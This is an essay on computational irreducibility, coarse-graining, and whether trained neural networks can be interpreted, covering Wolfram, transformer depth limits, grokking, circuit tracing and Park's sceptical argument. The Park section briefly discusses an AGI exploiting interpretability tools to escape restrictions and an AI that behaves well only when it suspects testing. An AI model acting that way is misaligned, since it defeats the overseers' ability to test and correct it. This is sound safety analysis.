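Irreducibility differs from undecidability. Anyone can find row 1,000 of an irreducible automaton by working through the rows, but no program can correctly answer every instance of an undecidable question, however long it runs. In *Life Without Death is P-complete*, Griffeath and Moore describe an automaton with both difficulties. Predicting it for a finite time is P-complete, and its long-term behaviour is undecidable for initial patterns with a repeating background.

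### Predictable at a larger scale

Wolfram suggested that complex systems are hard to model and understand because their processes are irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld objected in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that scientists rarely need every detail. They tested whether the 256 elementary cellular automata have coarse-grained descriptions, which drop detail and keep a few aggregate quantities.

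They first group the cells into blocks of N and work out what each block becomes after N steps, which depends only on the block and its two neighbours. They then replace each block with a simpler symbol, so that several blocks share the same one. This works only if the symbols of three neighbouring blocks always determine the middle block's next symbol. If they do, the symbols form a new automaton with its own rule. Running the original for N × t steps and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying the starting row and running the new automaton for t steps.

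Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. A cell becomes 1 only if it and its two neighbours were 111, 100 or 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in threes and wrote 1 for a block of 111 and 0 for any other block. The new automaton follows Rule 128, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both neighbours were 1. This works because three 1s in a row under Rule 146 can come only from five in a row one step earlier, seven two steps earlier, and nine, or three full blocks, three steps earlier.

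Rule 128 is easy to predict, since a cell is 1 after t steps only if it and every cell within t places of it were 1 at the start. A stretch of 101 blocks filled with 1s therefore shrinks to a single block after 50 steps of Rule 128, or 150 steps of Rule 146, and then disappears. This forecast is exact for solid stretches of 1s but leaves out all the finer patterns that make Rule 146 look random.

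Israeli and Goldenfeld managed to coarse-grain 240 of the 256 rules. The new automaton is sometimes about as complex as the old one, so coarse-graining a rule doesn't always make it easy to predict. The 16 failures include Rule 30 and its mirror images, but also Rule 154, which Wolfram's classification places among the simple rules. Failure to coarse-grain a rule is therefore not a reliable sign that the rule is complex. Israeli and Goldenfeld also didn't know whether larger blocks would have worked for these 16.

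Israeli and Goldenfeld's result for Rule 110 is weaker than it sounds. The block 01010 can occur in a starting row, but Rule 110 never produces it. If 01010 is replaced with 1 and every other block of five cells with 0, the new automaton is all 0s after one step. This correctly predicts something about Rule 110 at every later time, but it gives almost no information. *Prediction* (2010) overstates the finding by claiming that Rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable" from the right perspective. Israeli and Goldenfeld called the predictable version trivial. They also treated Rule 110 as proven to be irreducible because it is universal, whereas Zwirn and Delahaye list it only as a candidate.

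Israeli and Goldenfeld constructed an automaton in which every cell holds a letter and a digit. The letters follow Rule 110 and the digits follow Rule 128. The digits are easy to predict, however hard the letters are to predict. The example is artificial because the letters and digits never interact, but it shows that an irreducible process can still be predictable in some respects. Irreducibility rules out a shortcut to a particular answer, usually the complete state, but other questions about the same process may be easy to answer.

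The two-dimensional majority rule is a more natural example. Predicting its exact state at a given time is P-complete, but the bound on how long it takes to settle holds for every starting pattern. Even Rule 30 allows some predictions. When it starts from a single 1 in row 0, every row from row 2 onward begins with 110, and the fourth digit alternates between 0 and 1. Row 1,000, which has 2,001 digits, therefore begins with 1100. This can be proved from the eight entries of the rule without computing the rows in between.

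Zwirn and Delahaye end their paper with a much stronger conclusion. They suggest that if life or consciousness arose through an irreducible process, nobody could understand it, because understanding something means being able to predict its final state or at least anticipate it intuitively. This definition makes foresight a condition of understanding, and Moore's circuits are a good reason to reject it. Suppose the output cell of a large circuit turns on and someone asks why. Moore can answer that both inputs to the last AND gate were on, that one of them came from an OR gate with a signal on its left wire, and so on back to the starting pattern. This answer shows what each part does and which changes would have kept the output off. It can also be far shorter than the computation, because an OR gate needs only one signal and the explanation can leave out everything that happened on its other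 wires.

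## Wolfram's argument that trained networks compute irreducibly

Moore knew what every gate in his circuits was for because he designed them, but nobody designs the inside of a trained neural network. Wolfram thinks training usually produces computations whose parts have no purpose a person could name. In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), he bases this view on experiments with systems so simple that one picture can show everything they do.

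### Learning by random mutation

One of these systems is a cellular automaton with three colours, whose rule has 27 entries. Wolfram wanted a rule whose pattern starts from a single cell, survives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out. He started with a rule that produces nothing and changed one entry at random. He kept the change unless it moved the lifetime further from 40, then tried another. Repeating this eventually produced a lifetime of 40. Different runs found different rules, and he could not see the kind of procedure an engineer would design in any of them.

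A "rule array" is closer to a feedforward network. Every cell at every step has its own rule, much as every layer of a network has its own weights. In one experiment, each position in the array used either Rule 4 or Rule 146, and each mutation switched the rule at one position. Training the array this way produced patterns that lasted exactly 50 steps. Wolfram also trained an array to compute a function with a few jumps. The position of a black cell in the top row represented the input, and the position of a black cell in the bottom row represented the output. After 50,000 mutations, the array's outputs were close to the correct values.

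Wolfram says that such solutions just "happen to work". He compares them to a wall that someone builds from stones lying around. The only explanation for the wall's particular pattern is that those were the stones available.

### The premises

The argument has five premises, which rest on different kinds of support:

| | Premise | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random mutation can train very simple systems to do set tasks | Experiment |
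| 2 | The trained systems contain no mechanism that a person could identify | Inspecting pictures |
| 3 | Behaviour that looks this complicated is computationally irreducible | General principle |
| 4 | Large neural networks learn in essentially the same way | Experiments on small networks, and general principle |
| 5 | An irreducible process has no overall explanation, except in pockets | General principle |

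Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that nearly all systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple have equal computational power.

Wolfram concludes that there is a tradeoff between power and understandability. A system that makes full use of computation will compute irreducibly, so nobody can explain in general terms why it works. If engineers forced it to be understandable, it would lose most of that power.

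Wolfram allows that every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, where a shorter description works, as the gas laws describe a gas without following each molecule. In machine learning, he points to the smooth curves that describe how the error falls during training. He isn't sure we can learn anything from such pockets about how a network processes information.

### From "looks complicated" to "is irreducible"

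Wolfram's experiments support the first premise well, but he didn't test the third by searching for shortcuts. He writes only that the trained systems use processes "we can expect" to be irreducible. A process that looks random can still have shortcuts. Rule 90, for example, can produce random-looking rows from a random start, yet it has a large shortcut. Rule 146, which Wolfram used in his own arrays, also looks random, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found a simpler rule that predicts part of its behaviour.

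If an array is well trained, anyone who knows the function Wolfram trained it to compute can also predict where the black cell will end up without running the array. The route from the top row to the bottom is still hard to describe. Since people can predict the result without being able to explain how it comes about, a lack of shortcuts to the result can't be what makes these systems opaque.

Irreducibility concerns how the work grows as a process continues, but an array of 50 rows stops after 50 rows, just as a forward pass stops after its last layer. For a fixed array with a limited number of inputs, a list of the outputs is already a shortcut. Wolfram could reply that the steps are irreducible even if the result isn't, but that claim has to be a practical one, that no computation requiring much less work gives nearly the same results. Engineers have tested this on large networks, mostly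 to save money.

### From rule arrays to large networks

Random mutation keeps any change that does no harm, so useless complications can build up in an array. In one run Wolfram made 1,705 mutations and kept 780. He also tried choosing the best available mutation at every step. This method found a solution that he calls very "mechanical", if slow, when the task was to reach a set lifetime starting from a uniform array, but it got stuck on the function with jumps.

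Ordinary training resembles this second method more than the first, since the gradient shows which way to change every weight. Engineers often add weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and so tends to remove those that don't help. Wolfram's arrays may therefore be untidy because of the way he trained them.

Size may also affect how easy a network is to understand. Wolfram built some arrays by standard engineering methods, and they were easier to follow but larger than those produced by mutation. Large networks have room for such solutions, but training may not produce them.

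Wolfram also examined ordinary neural networks. When he plotted the values inside one with about 100 weights and constants, they looked complicated. But he showed exactly how a network with one middle layer builds its output. Each middle unit contributes a ramp that starts at a certain input, and the ramps add up to the function the network computes.

### Removing layers and guessing tokens

A language model can lose several layers and keep most of its performance, which suggests that not every layer does an indispensable part of an irreducible computation. *SimDiff* (2026) describes a way of choosing which layers to remove. Using this method to remove a quarter of LLaMA2-7B preserved over 91% of the model's performance. Removing 12 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B made that model up to 1.49 times as fast.

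A single linear map, which only multiplies and adds, can also replace part of what several layers compute. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) evaluated about 53,000 shortened models, with and without a repair that substitutes such a map for the missing layers. With the repair, the best layers to remove formed one continuous block. Methods that chose layers without considering the repair missed the best result by up to 189%.

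Distillation, in which engineers train a small model to imitate a large one, is another kind of shortcut. TREPAN similarly builds decision trees that imitate a trained network.

Speculative decoding uses a small model to speed up a large one without changing the large model's output probabilities. The small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass. Suppose the small model gives "rain" a probability of 60% and "snow" 40%, while the large model gives them 45% and 55%. The program always accepts a guess of "snow". It accepts a guess of "rain" 75% of the time (45/60) and otherwise writes "snow". "Rain" therefore appears 60% × 75% = 45% of the time, just as it would with the large model alone.

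If the large model accepts each guess with probability α, and the small model guesses k tokens at a time, the average number of tokens per pass of the large model is

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and k = 5, this is about 3.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical speed-up of two to three times. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026) points out that the speed-up depends on more than the number of accepted tokens, because better guesses can take longer to make.

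These results don't disprove irreducibility in the strict sense. A shortened model makes more mistakes, and in speculative decoding the large model still has to process every token. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition also allows a program to be faster by a constant factor. But much smaller computations produce most of the same outputs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole computation is necessary. They don't explain those outputs, however, since the small model that guesses the tokens can be as opaque as the large one.

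### What a single pass can compute

Mathematicians have also studied how much sequential work a forward pass can do. Most language models are transformers, networks whose layers combine attention with operations on each token separately. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) compares transformers with threshold circuits, whose gates each count how many of their inputs are 1 and check the count against a fixed limit. For example, a gate that requires at most three 1s outputs 0 for 110011, which has four.

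A threshold circuit of fixed depth can provably do everything a transformer does in one pass, if the number of digits the transformer uses for each value grows no faster than the logarithm of the length of the text. Longer texts require only a wider circuit. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers in this class when they answer without written reasoning.

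P-complete problems, such as predicting Rule 110, are the nearest thing to provably irreducible problems. No transformer of this kind can solve one in a single pass for inputs of every length unless TC⁰ equals P, which is probably false.

Merrill and Sabharwal stress that the limit applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases. It also depends on unproved conjectures about complexity classes. Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit in 2024 that needs no conjecture, but it applies only to astronomically long texts, as *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes. It says that a transformer with L layers fails at a chain of L lookups, each depending on the last, if

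H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

Here H is the number of attention heads in a layer, d is how many numbers each head handles, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the text in tokens. If H × d is 4,096 and p is 16, the left side is 65,536. Even with one layer, the limit would apply only to texts of about 10⁷⁷ tokens or more.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) instead calculate limits for existing models. They count how many operations must happen one after another if a computer does everything else at the same time. Adding six numbers takes three steps, because the computer can add pairs in parallel. By this count, unit A in the small network with units A, B and C takes five steps: one for the multiplications, three for adding the products and the constant, and one for the cut-off. Unit C takes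 four more, so the network is nine steps deep, although it performs 27 operations.

At the maximum text length, a pass through Google's Gemma 3 models has a depth of at most 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps to the limit for the larger model, which performs tens of billions of multiplications per token. A pass is therefore shallow compared with the amount of work it does, and it is hard to understand mainly because so much happens at once. Rule 30, by contrast, is a tiny rule that can be run for any number of steps.

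### Why written reasoning allows longer computations

In a transformer, results move only from earlier layers to later ones. The first layer can use a result from the last layer only if the model outputs it as a token and takes that token as input in the next pass. Models do this when they write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. A thousand tokens of reasoning give the larger Gemma model up to nearly 12 million sequential steps.

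*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much reasoning tokens add to what a transformer can compute from an input of n tokens. If the number of reasoning tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, they add little. If it grows in proportion to n, transformers can imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. In the proof, each token records one step of a Turing machine. A model could similarly predict Rule 110 by writing out the cells row by row, looking up three earlier cells for each new one.

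Adding layers as the text gets longer would also help. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a depth proportional to the logarithm of the text's length is enough to simulate machines with a fixed number of states and to tell whether two points in a graph are connected.

Some problems require many reasoning steps from any transformer. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that raising the number of steps to a slightly higher power always makes new problems solvable. For example, transformers can solve some problems with about n^1.01 steps that they can't solve with any fixed multiple of n. This result resembles irreducibility, but it shows only that such problems exist, not which questions to a chatbot are among them.

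When a task requires a long sequential computation, the model has to work through the steps in the text it writes. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) shows that a shallow circuit can read the answer from a finished chain, so the sequential work must be in the chain. People can often read such a chain, although the proof doesn't require it to be readable or honest. This irreducibility would come from the task. A person solving the same problem by hand would also need many steps, and could still explain each one.

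### Adding on a clock face

Researchers have found mechanisms inside some trained networks, including one that learned to add. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. The network's dimensions imply that it has about 226,000 weights.

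It works by turning numbers into angles, like the positions of a clock's hand. At frequency k, the number a turns the hand through a × k/113 of a full circle. Adding two numbers then means adding two turns. Complete circles make no difference to where the hand ends up, just as multiples of 113 make no difference to the remainder. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

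cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Each possible answer c then gets a score that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, some of the scores for 100 + 50 are:

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
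| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14 alone, 45 scores almost as well as the right answer, 53. The other frequencies separate the two, and no wrong answer gets a higher total than 53 does.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. In the middle layer, a single frequency explains most of the behaviour of each of 433 units, out of 512. Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five reduced its error by 70%.

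The explanation also helped explain grokking. The network first memorised its training examples, then appeared to make no progress on new ones for thousands of rounds of training while it gradually built the clock mechanism. Its performance on new examples jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump but had no general way to predict when it would happen.

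### The wrong order makes it look like noise

Networks that multiply seemed much messier than networks that add, because earlier researchers had found all frequencies mixed together in them. Nguyen (2026) showed in *The Discrete-Log Clock* that the frequencies looked mixed because those researchers had listed the numbers in the wrong order.

A smaller case shows the right order. Dividing the successive powers of 3 by 7, starting with 3⁰, leaves remainders of 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which then repeat. The remainder 2 comes from 3² and the remainder 4 from 3⁴. To multiply 2 by 4, we add the exponents to get 3⁶, which has remainder 1, as does 2 × 4 = 8. Replacing each remainder with its exponent turns multiplication into addition.

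Nguyen did the same for 113, whose non-zero remainders are also all powers of 3. None of the network's 512 middle units responded mainly to one frequency with the numbers in their usual order, but 496 did in the new order. The network turned out to use the clock method with four main frequencies. This mechanism appeared in about 80% of runs with different random seeds.

This is a reason for caution about Wolfram's second premise. Someone who plotted this network in the usual order would have seen apparent noise and might have concluded that it had no mechanism. This doesn't show that Wolfram's arrays also contain hidden order, but looking at pictures of them can't rule it out.

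*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that networks learn different mechanisms for addition under different training settings, and proposes a single abstract method behind them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that adds numbers shown as images. In all these cases the researchers already knew the mathematics of the task, but there is no comparable theory of what a chatbot does.

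### Tracing circuits in a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic looked for mechanisms in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, they trained a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then drew a graph of which features influenced which others on a given prompt. The graph is only a hypothesis about how the real model works, so they tested it by changing the corresponding activity in the real model.

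Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model could plan a rhyme. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing those features at that point changed how the second line ended. They found such planning in about half of the poems they examined.

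The method gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The substitute is imperfect, and the method takes the model's attention patterns as given without explaining them. The examples are also a biased sample, because the researchers chose to present their successes.

The tools found a mechanism in a quarter of the cases, which is enough to reject the claim that there is never one to find, but not enough to show that there always is. In the other cases, the tools may have missed the mechanism, or there may have been none that a person could follow. Wolfram could call the successes pockets of reducibility, but he doubted that such pockets would show how a network processes information, and the Texas step does show this. Unless he can say in advance how large or how common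 the pockets are, his theory fits almost any result.

### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Two other arguments lead to conclusions like Wolfram's without relying on irreducible processes. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures the complexity of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem shows that any explanation much simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. If the explanation matched the model on every input, its program would also compute the model's function, so the model would be just as simple.

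The theorem is correct but weak, because one disagreement is enough to satisfy it. In the small network with units A, B and C, the rule "repeat A's output" is wrong for one of the 32 inputs but is still a useful summary, particularly for someone who also knows the exception.

A large network can also compute a simple function. The addition network has about 226,000 weights, but if it always answers correctly, one line of code gives the same answers. That line can describe the network's outputs perfectly without contradicting the theorem. But it doesn't explain how the network works, which shows that Rao's definition of an explanation leaves out mechanisms.

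Rao also concludes that explanations of smooth functions must get exponentially longer as the number of inputs grows. Rao divides the space of inputs into boxes, much as Thrun's rules did. With ten divisions per input, two inputs need 100 boxes and a picture of 784 pixels needs 10⁷⁸⁴. But this is the length of a box-by-box description, and other kinds can be much shorter. The total brightness of the 784 pixels is also a smooth function, and the phrase "total brightness" describes it completely. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate for the inputs that matter.

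### Are the valuable abilities the unexplainable ones?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes the stronger claim that the valuable abilities of language models are the ones that rules can't capture. Cheng takes a full explanation of a language model to be a set of readable rules that gives its behaviour on every input. Such a set would be an expert system, the kind of program that engineers in the 1980s built by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into if-then rules. If people could fully explain a language model, an expert system could therefore match it, but expert systems are much weaker than language models.

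The argument confuses the expert systems that people built with all those that are possible. Engineers couldn't get enough good rules out of interviews, but that doesn't show that nobody could extract better ones from a trained network. Even if a complete set of rules were impossible, some valuable abilities might still have an explanation. In the addition network, the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues explained accounted for all the useful computation, and the network performed better without the rest. That network is very small, but it still counts against Cheng's claim that what is valuable is also what can't be explained, because the claim is meant to hold in principle.

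Cheng also argues that language can't capture a system in which many continuous quantities influence one another at once. But Newton's laws describe such a system, and an explanation doesn't have to consist of if-then rules.

### Useful without being complete

Wolfram, Rao and Cheng all set the high standard of explaining everything a network does. Cheng accepts that partial explanations are still worth having because they can expose dangerous blind spots. Partial explanations are possible even for the wall in Wolfram's analogy. There may be no reason for the wall's overall pattern, but a mason can say which stones hold up the lintel and what would fall if one were removed.

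An incomplete explanation can't prove that a network will never do something harmful, because the harmful behaviour may come from the unexplained part. But for many decisions, people need to know only one thing about a network. Evidence that a network treated asthma as a good sign would have been reason enough for the doctors in Pittsburgh not to rely on it, even if they didn't know how every weight contributed to a prediction.

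## Coarse-grained prediction and the case against interpretability

A partial explanation of a network is most valuable if it helps people foresee what the network will do in situations nobody has tested. Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, doubts that detailed study of a network's insides can do this reliably. The essay appeared on the forum LessWrong and concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. Its argument has four steps:

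1. An AGI that acts in the world forms a single complex system with its environment.
2. This combined system is probably computationally irreducible.
3. The most efficient way to forecast an irreducible system is to run it, which here means running the AGI in the exact environment where it will work.
4. So detailed study of the AGI's internals is unlikely to give reliable forecasts, at least in the time researchers will have.

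Wolfram's argument was about the computation inside a network, while Park's also covers everything the network acts on and everything that acts on it. One objection to Wolfram is that a forward pass stops after a fixed number of layers. Park's argument avoids this objection because an AI that negotiates a contract can go on for weeks, and its tenth message depends on the replies to the first nine. Even someone who understood the network perfectly couldn't predict the tenth message without knowing what the other side would write.

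Including the environment also weakens the conclusion. An engineer who understands a lift can't predict which floor it will be on at noon tomorrow, because that depends on who presses the buttons. But she knows from studying the mechanism that it won't move with its doors open.

Park accepts that coarse-grained models can forecast some aspects of irreducible systems. Fisher's principle, for example, explains why most species have about as many males as females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 young. Each male has 8 offspring on average and each female has 2, so parents who have sons get more grandchildren, and any inherited tendency to have sons spreads until the sexes are about equal in number. This forecast requires no knowledge of particular genes. Park considers such precise results rare but expects the best forecasts about AGI to come from similarly simple models, such as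 those of game theory. Park therefore favours simple safety measures, such as limiting the actions an AGI can take.

### An argument from ecology

Park takes the case for the second step from Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*. They distinguish a system's intrinsic predictability, the best any model could achieve, from its realised predictability, what existing models achieve. They argue that ecosystems have low intrinsic predictability because they are irreducible. They give three reasons. Nobody can list in advance which features of a new environment will matter to a species. Possible interactions multiply as species arrive, from 45 pairs among 10 species to 190 among 20. Living things also create opportunities that didn't exist before, as trees did for the animals that live in them.

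Park thinks the same three factors probably apply to large AI systems, but doesn't work out how. An AI that writes software, for example, would change the software it later has to work with, and people would change how they behave once they knew what it could do.

However, these reasons mostly describe ignorance of the rules. Rule 30 is hard to predict even though all eight of its entries are known. An ecologist often doesn't know how two species that have never met will affect each other, so forecasting would be hard even if the process had a shortcut. Beckage and colleagues point out that ecologists still can't tell in advance which introduced species will become invasive. Irreducibility could explain that failure, but so could poor models and missing data, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell these explanations apart. Ecologists also disagree on this, and Pennekamp (2017) contrasts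 the view of Beckage and colleagues with work in which mechanistic models made precise and reliable predictions.

Beckage and colleagues illustrate irreducibility with a three-colour cellular automaton in which changing one starting cell leads to a very different pattern. Park uses the same picture. The picture shows sensitive dependence, which Rule 90 also has even though there is a large shortcut for computing it. Beckage and colleagues also ran their automaton from 100,000 random starting rows and plotted the distribution of the sum of a row's values after 100 steps. Anyone with that plot could give the odds for the row sum from a new random start without running the automaton, so even their main example allows a coarse-grained forecast.

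They add that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour afterwards by following the chain of interactions, even though this may not help them predict what comes next. An irreducible system can therefore still be explained. This doesn't satisfy Park, who thinks the main benefit of interpretability would be to reveal harmful behaviour in time to prevent it.

### How much prediction is enough?

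The third step of the argument infers that if a system is irreducible, the only way to find out what it will do is to run it, but irreducibility concerns exact answers. In *Setting the Demons Loose*, Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022) examines several definitions and concludes that irreducibility guarantees unpredictability only if predictions must cover every case, extend over unlimited time or be perfectly precise. No scientific forecast meets these standards, but people still find forecasts useful.

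Weather forecasters grade their predictions with the Brier score. For each day, they take the probability they gave to each outcome, subtract 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. They add up the squares for the day and average the totals over all days. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst scores 2. Tabatabaei Ghomi imagines two people who each name the right outcome on six days out of ten. The one who is always 60% confident scores 0.48, while the one who is always 90% confident scores 0.66. Prediction is therefore a matter of degree, and a forecaster can be better at it without being right more often.

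A commenter on Park's essay similarly objected that irreducibility turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no property. The commenter added that every science except fundamental physics relies on coarse-grained models. Some of these models work well in new conditions, as in chemistry, and others work badly, as in ecology. Networks are complicated, like ecosystems, but experiments on them are as repeatable as those in chemistry, so it is hard to predict whether interpretability's models will work well in new conditions.

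### Cheap forecasts from the inside

Other commenters accepted that nobody will predict an AGI's every action but denied that this makes interpretability useless. One of them, Erik, gave the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Anyone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. If researchers examined an unfamiliar network and found that it searched through possible moves and gave high values to winning positions, they could guess that it was good at chess before it had played a game.

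The example shows that a system can be predictable in the respect that matters even when its details are unpredictable. It is weaker evidence for the value of looking inside the system, since most people who expect AlphaZero to win know its record rather than how it works. Understanding the internals matters more when there is no relevant record. Tests of the small network with units A, B and C could easily miss the one input where C doesn't repeat A's output, but someone who had noticed that B can override A would predict the exception.

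Park replied that researchers would have to be extremely lucky to find such facts quickly in a large system. Park also worried that an AGI could exploit interpretability tools to escape its restrictions, so slow methods might help it more than they help researchers. Another commenter, Beren, thought this unlikely, because researchers can inspect the weights before they run the system and don't have to tell it which tools they use. Park agreed that secrecy would help and suggested keeping plans for such tools off the internet and out of training data.

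Running the system to see what it does has its own problems. Erik asked how anyone could test whether an AI would betray its users without giving it a chance to do so. An AI that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would pass. The exact environment that Park's third step requires also doesn't exist yet, and running the AI in the real environment would reveal a betrayal only by letting it happen.

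A commenter named Beth thought the argument proved too much, because people are also complex, yet we can predict a lot about them from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed and said the main point had been that it is hard to identify a person's intentions from access to their brain. But that is a different claim, about the difficulty of finding the right quantities inside a system. A system's goals could be easy or hard to read whether or not there is a shortcut to predicting its exact future.

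### The comparison with brains

Park offers the Human Brain Project as a cautionary tale, describing it as a $1.6 billion attempt to build a causally accurate model of the brain. Almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it, and Park attributes its failure to irreducibility. The newspaper report that Park quotes gives other reasons. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan called a large simulation premature, and the project had sidelined researchers who studied thought and behaviour. Beren, who had worked in neuroscience, suspected ordinary mismanagement and inflated goals.

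Beren also listed the advantages interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. They can measure, change and copy a network exactly, and they know its complete wiring, its learning rule and the data it was trained on. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice and then record only a tiny fraction of the relevant cells.

In the essay, Park expected easier access to a network's internals to speed up research only moderately, because it doesn't remove irreducibility. Park later argued, in reply to another commenter, that researchers won't fully know the environment in which the AI will eventually work, so an account that holds in every environment they have tested may fail in the next. This is Park's best point, and it doesn't depend on irreducibility. It applies equally to behavioural tests, which also take place in known environments. Park thinks simple models based on sound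 principles are more likely to carry over to new environments, and gives evolution as an example. Biologists worked out from behaviour, not genes, that animals pursue sex and survival rather than a large number of descendants for its own sake. Contraception shows the difference, because it allows sex without reproduction. But contraception already existed when people drew this lesson from it, so the example is stronger evidence that coarse-grained models can explain behaviour than that they can predict it.

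### Studying networks from the top down

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) reach a conclusion similar to Park's without relying on irreducibility. They argue that networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts influence one another weakly, and that scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists don't follow every molecule of air, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. A large model's weights fill terabytes, so Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a paragraph could capture what the model does. If one could, engineers should be able to build a far smaller model that did the same.

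Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, representation engineering, involves finding patterns of activity across many units that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthening or weakening those patterns. They would therefore look for coarse-grained quantities in broad patterns in the network's internal state, whereas Park would look mainly at behaviour and incentives.

They also argue that compressing a model into a short explanation loses the rare cases where no simple rule works, and that these cases are often the dangerous ones. This argument counts against their own method, because a measure of overall honesty is also a compressed description and could miss a rare lie just as a simplified circuit could.

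In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) answers this kind of scepticism by arguing that networks should be easier to understand than organisms, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and biologists haven't given up on understanding organisms. This is a fair reply to Hendrycks and Hiscott, although people designed the training procedure and not the mechanisms it produced. It is less effective against Park, since an AI that interacts with the outside world is no longer a closed system.

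### Weather and climate

Weather is the standard example of a system that is predictable in some respects but not others. As Beckage and colleagues note, errors in measuring the atmosphere grow so fast that many aspects of the weather can't be forecast more than about two weeks ahead. Scientists can still predict the climate over much longer periods. Nobody knows whether it will rain in Paris on 14 July ten years from now, but that July will almost certainly be warmer than the January before it. The seasons differ because the angle of the sunlight changes, and that angle doesn't depend on today's weather.

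The logistic map at r = 4 also has a kind of climate. Its formula, xₙ = sin²(2ⁿθ), doubles an angle at every step, and for almost every starting point the angles end up spread evenly around the circle. The value is below 0.1 when the angle is less than about 18.4 degrees from the nearest multiple of a half-turn. That distance can be at most 90 degrees, so the map spends 18.4/90, or about 20%, of its steps below 0.1. Even a very precise measurement of the starting value doesn't give the exact state beyond a few dozen steps, but about 20% of the next million steps would still be below 0.1.

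Averages like this are reliable because the motion visits all its possible states in fixed proportions. This is also why the statistical theory of three bodies works for chaotic encounters and fails for regular ones. Beckage and colleagues doubt that most ecosystems mix this thoroughly. We may be able to predict the rough make-up of a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap, and in a small wood one gap can matter. Beckage and colleagues also know of no general theory for identifying which quantities become more predictable when we drop detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld likewise had to search for coarse-grained descriptions of their automata one rule at a time.

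Some statistics about an AI used by millions of people should be predictable in the way the climate is. If it gives 20 harmful answers in a random sample of 100,000 conversations, it will probably give about 200 in the next million of the same kind. A single AI agent with access to a bank's payment system provides no such large sample to average over, and one of its actions may matter more than all the others together.

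### Forecasting a model before training it

Engineers already make one successful coarse-grained forecast about networks. A language model's loss is its average error in predicting the next token, and it tends to fall smoothly as engineers use more computing power for training. A scaling law describes this with a formula such as

L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

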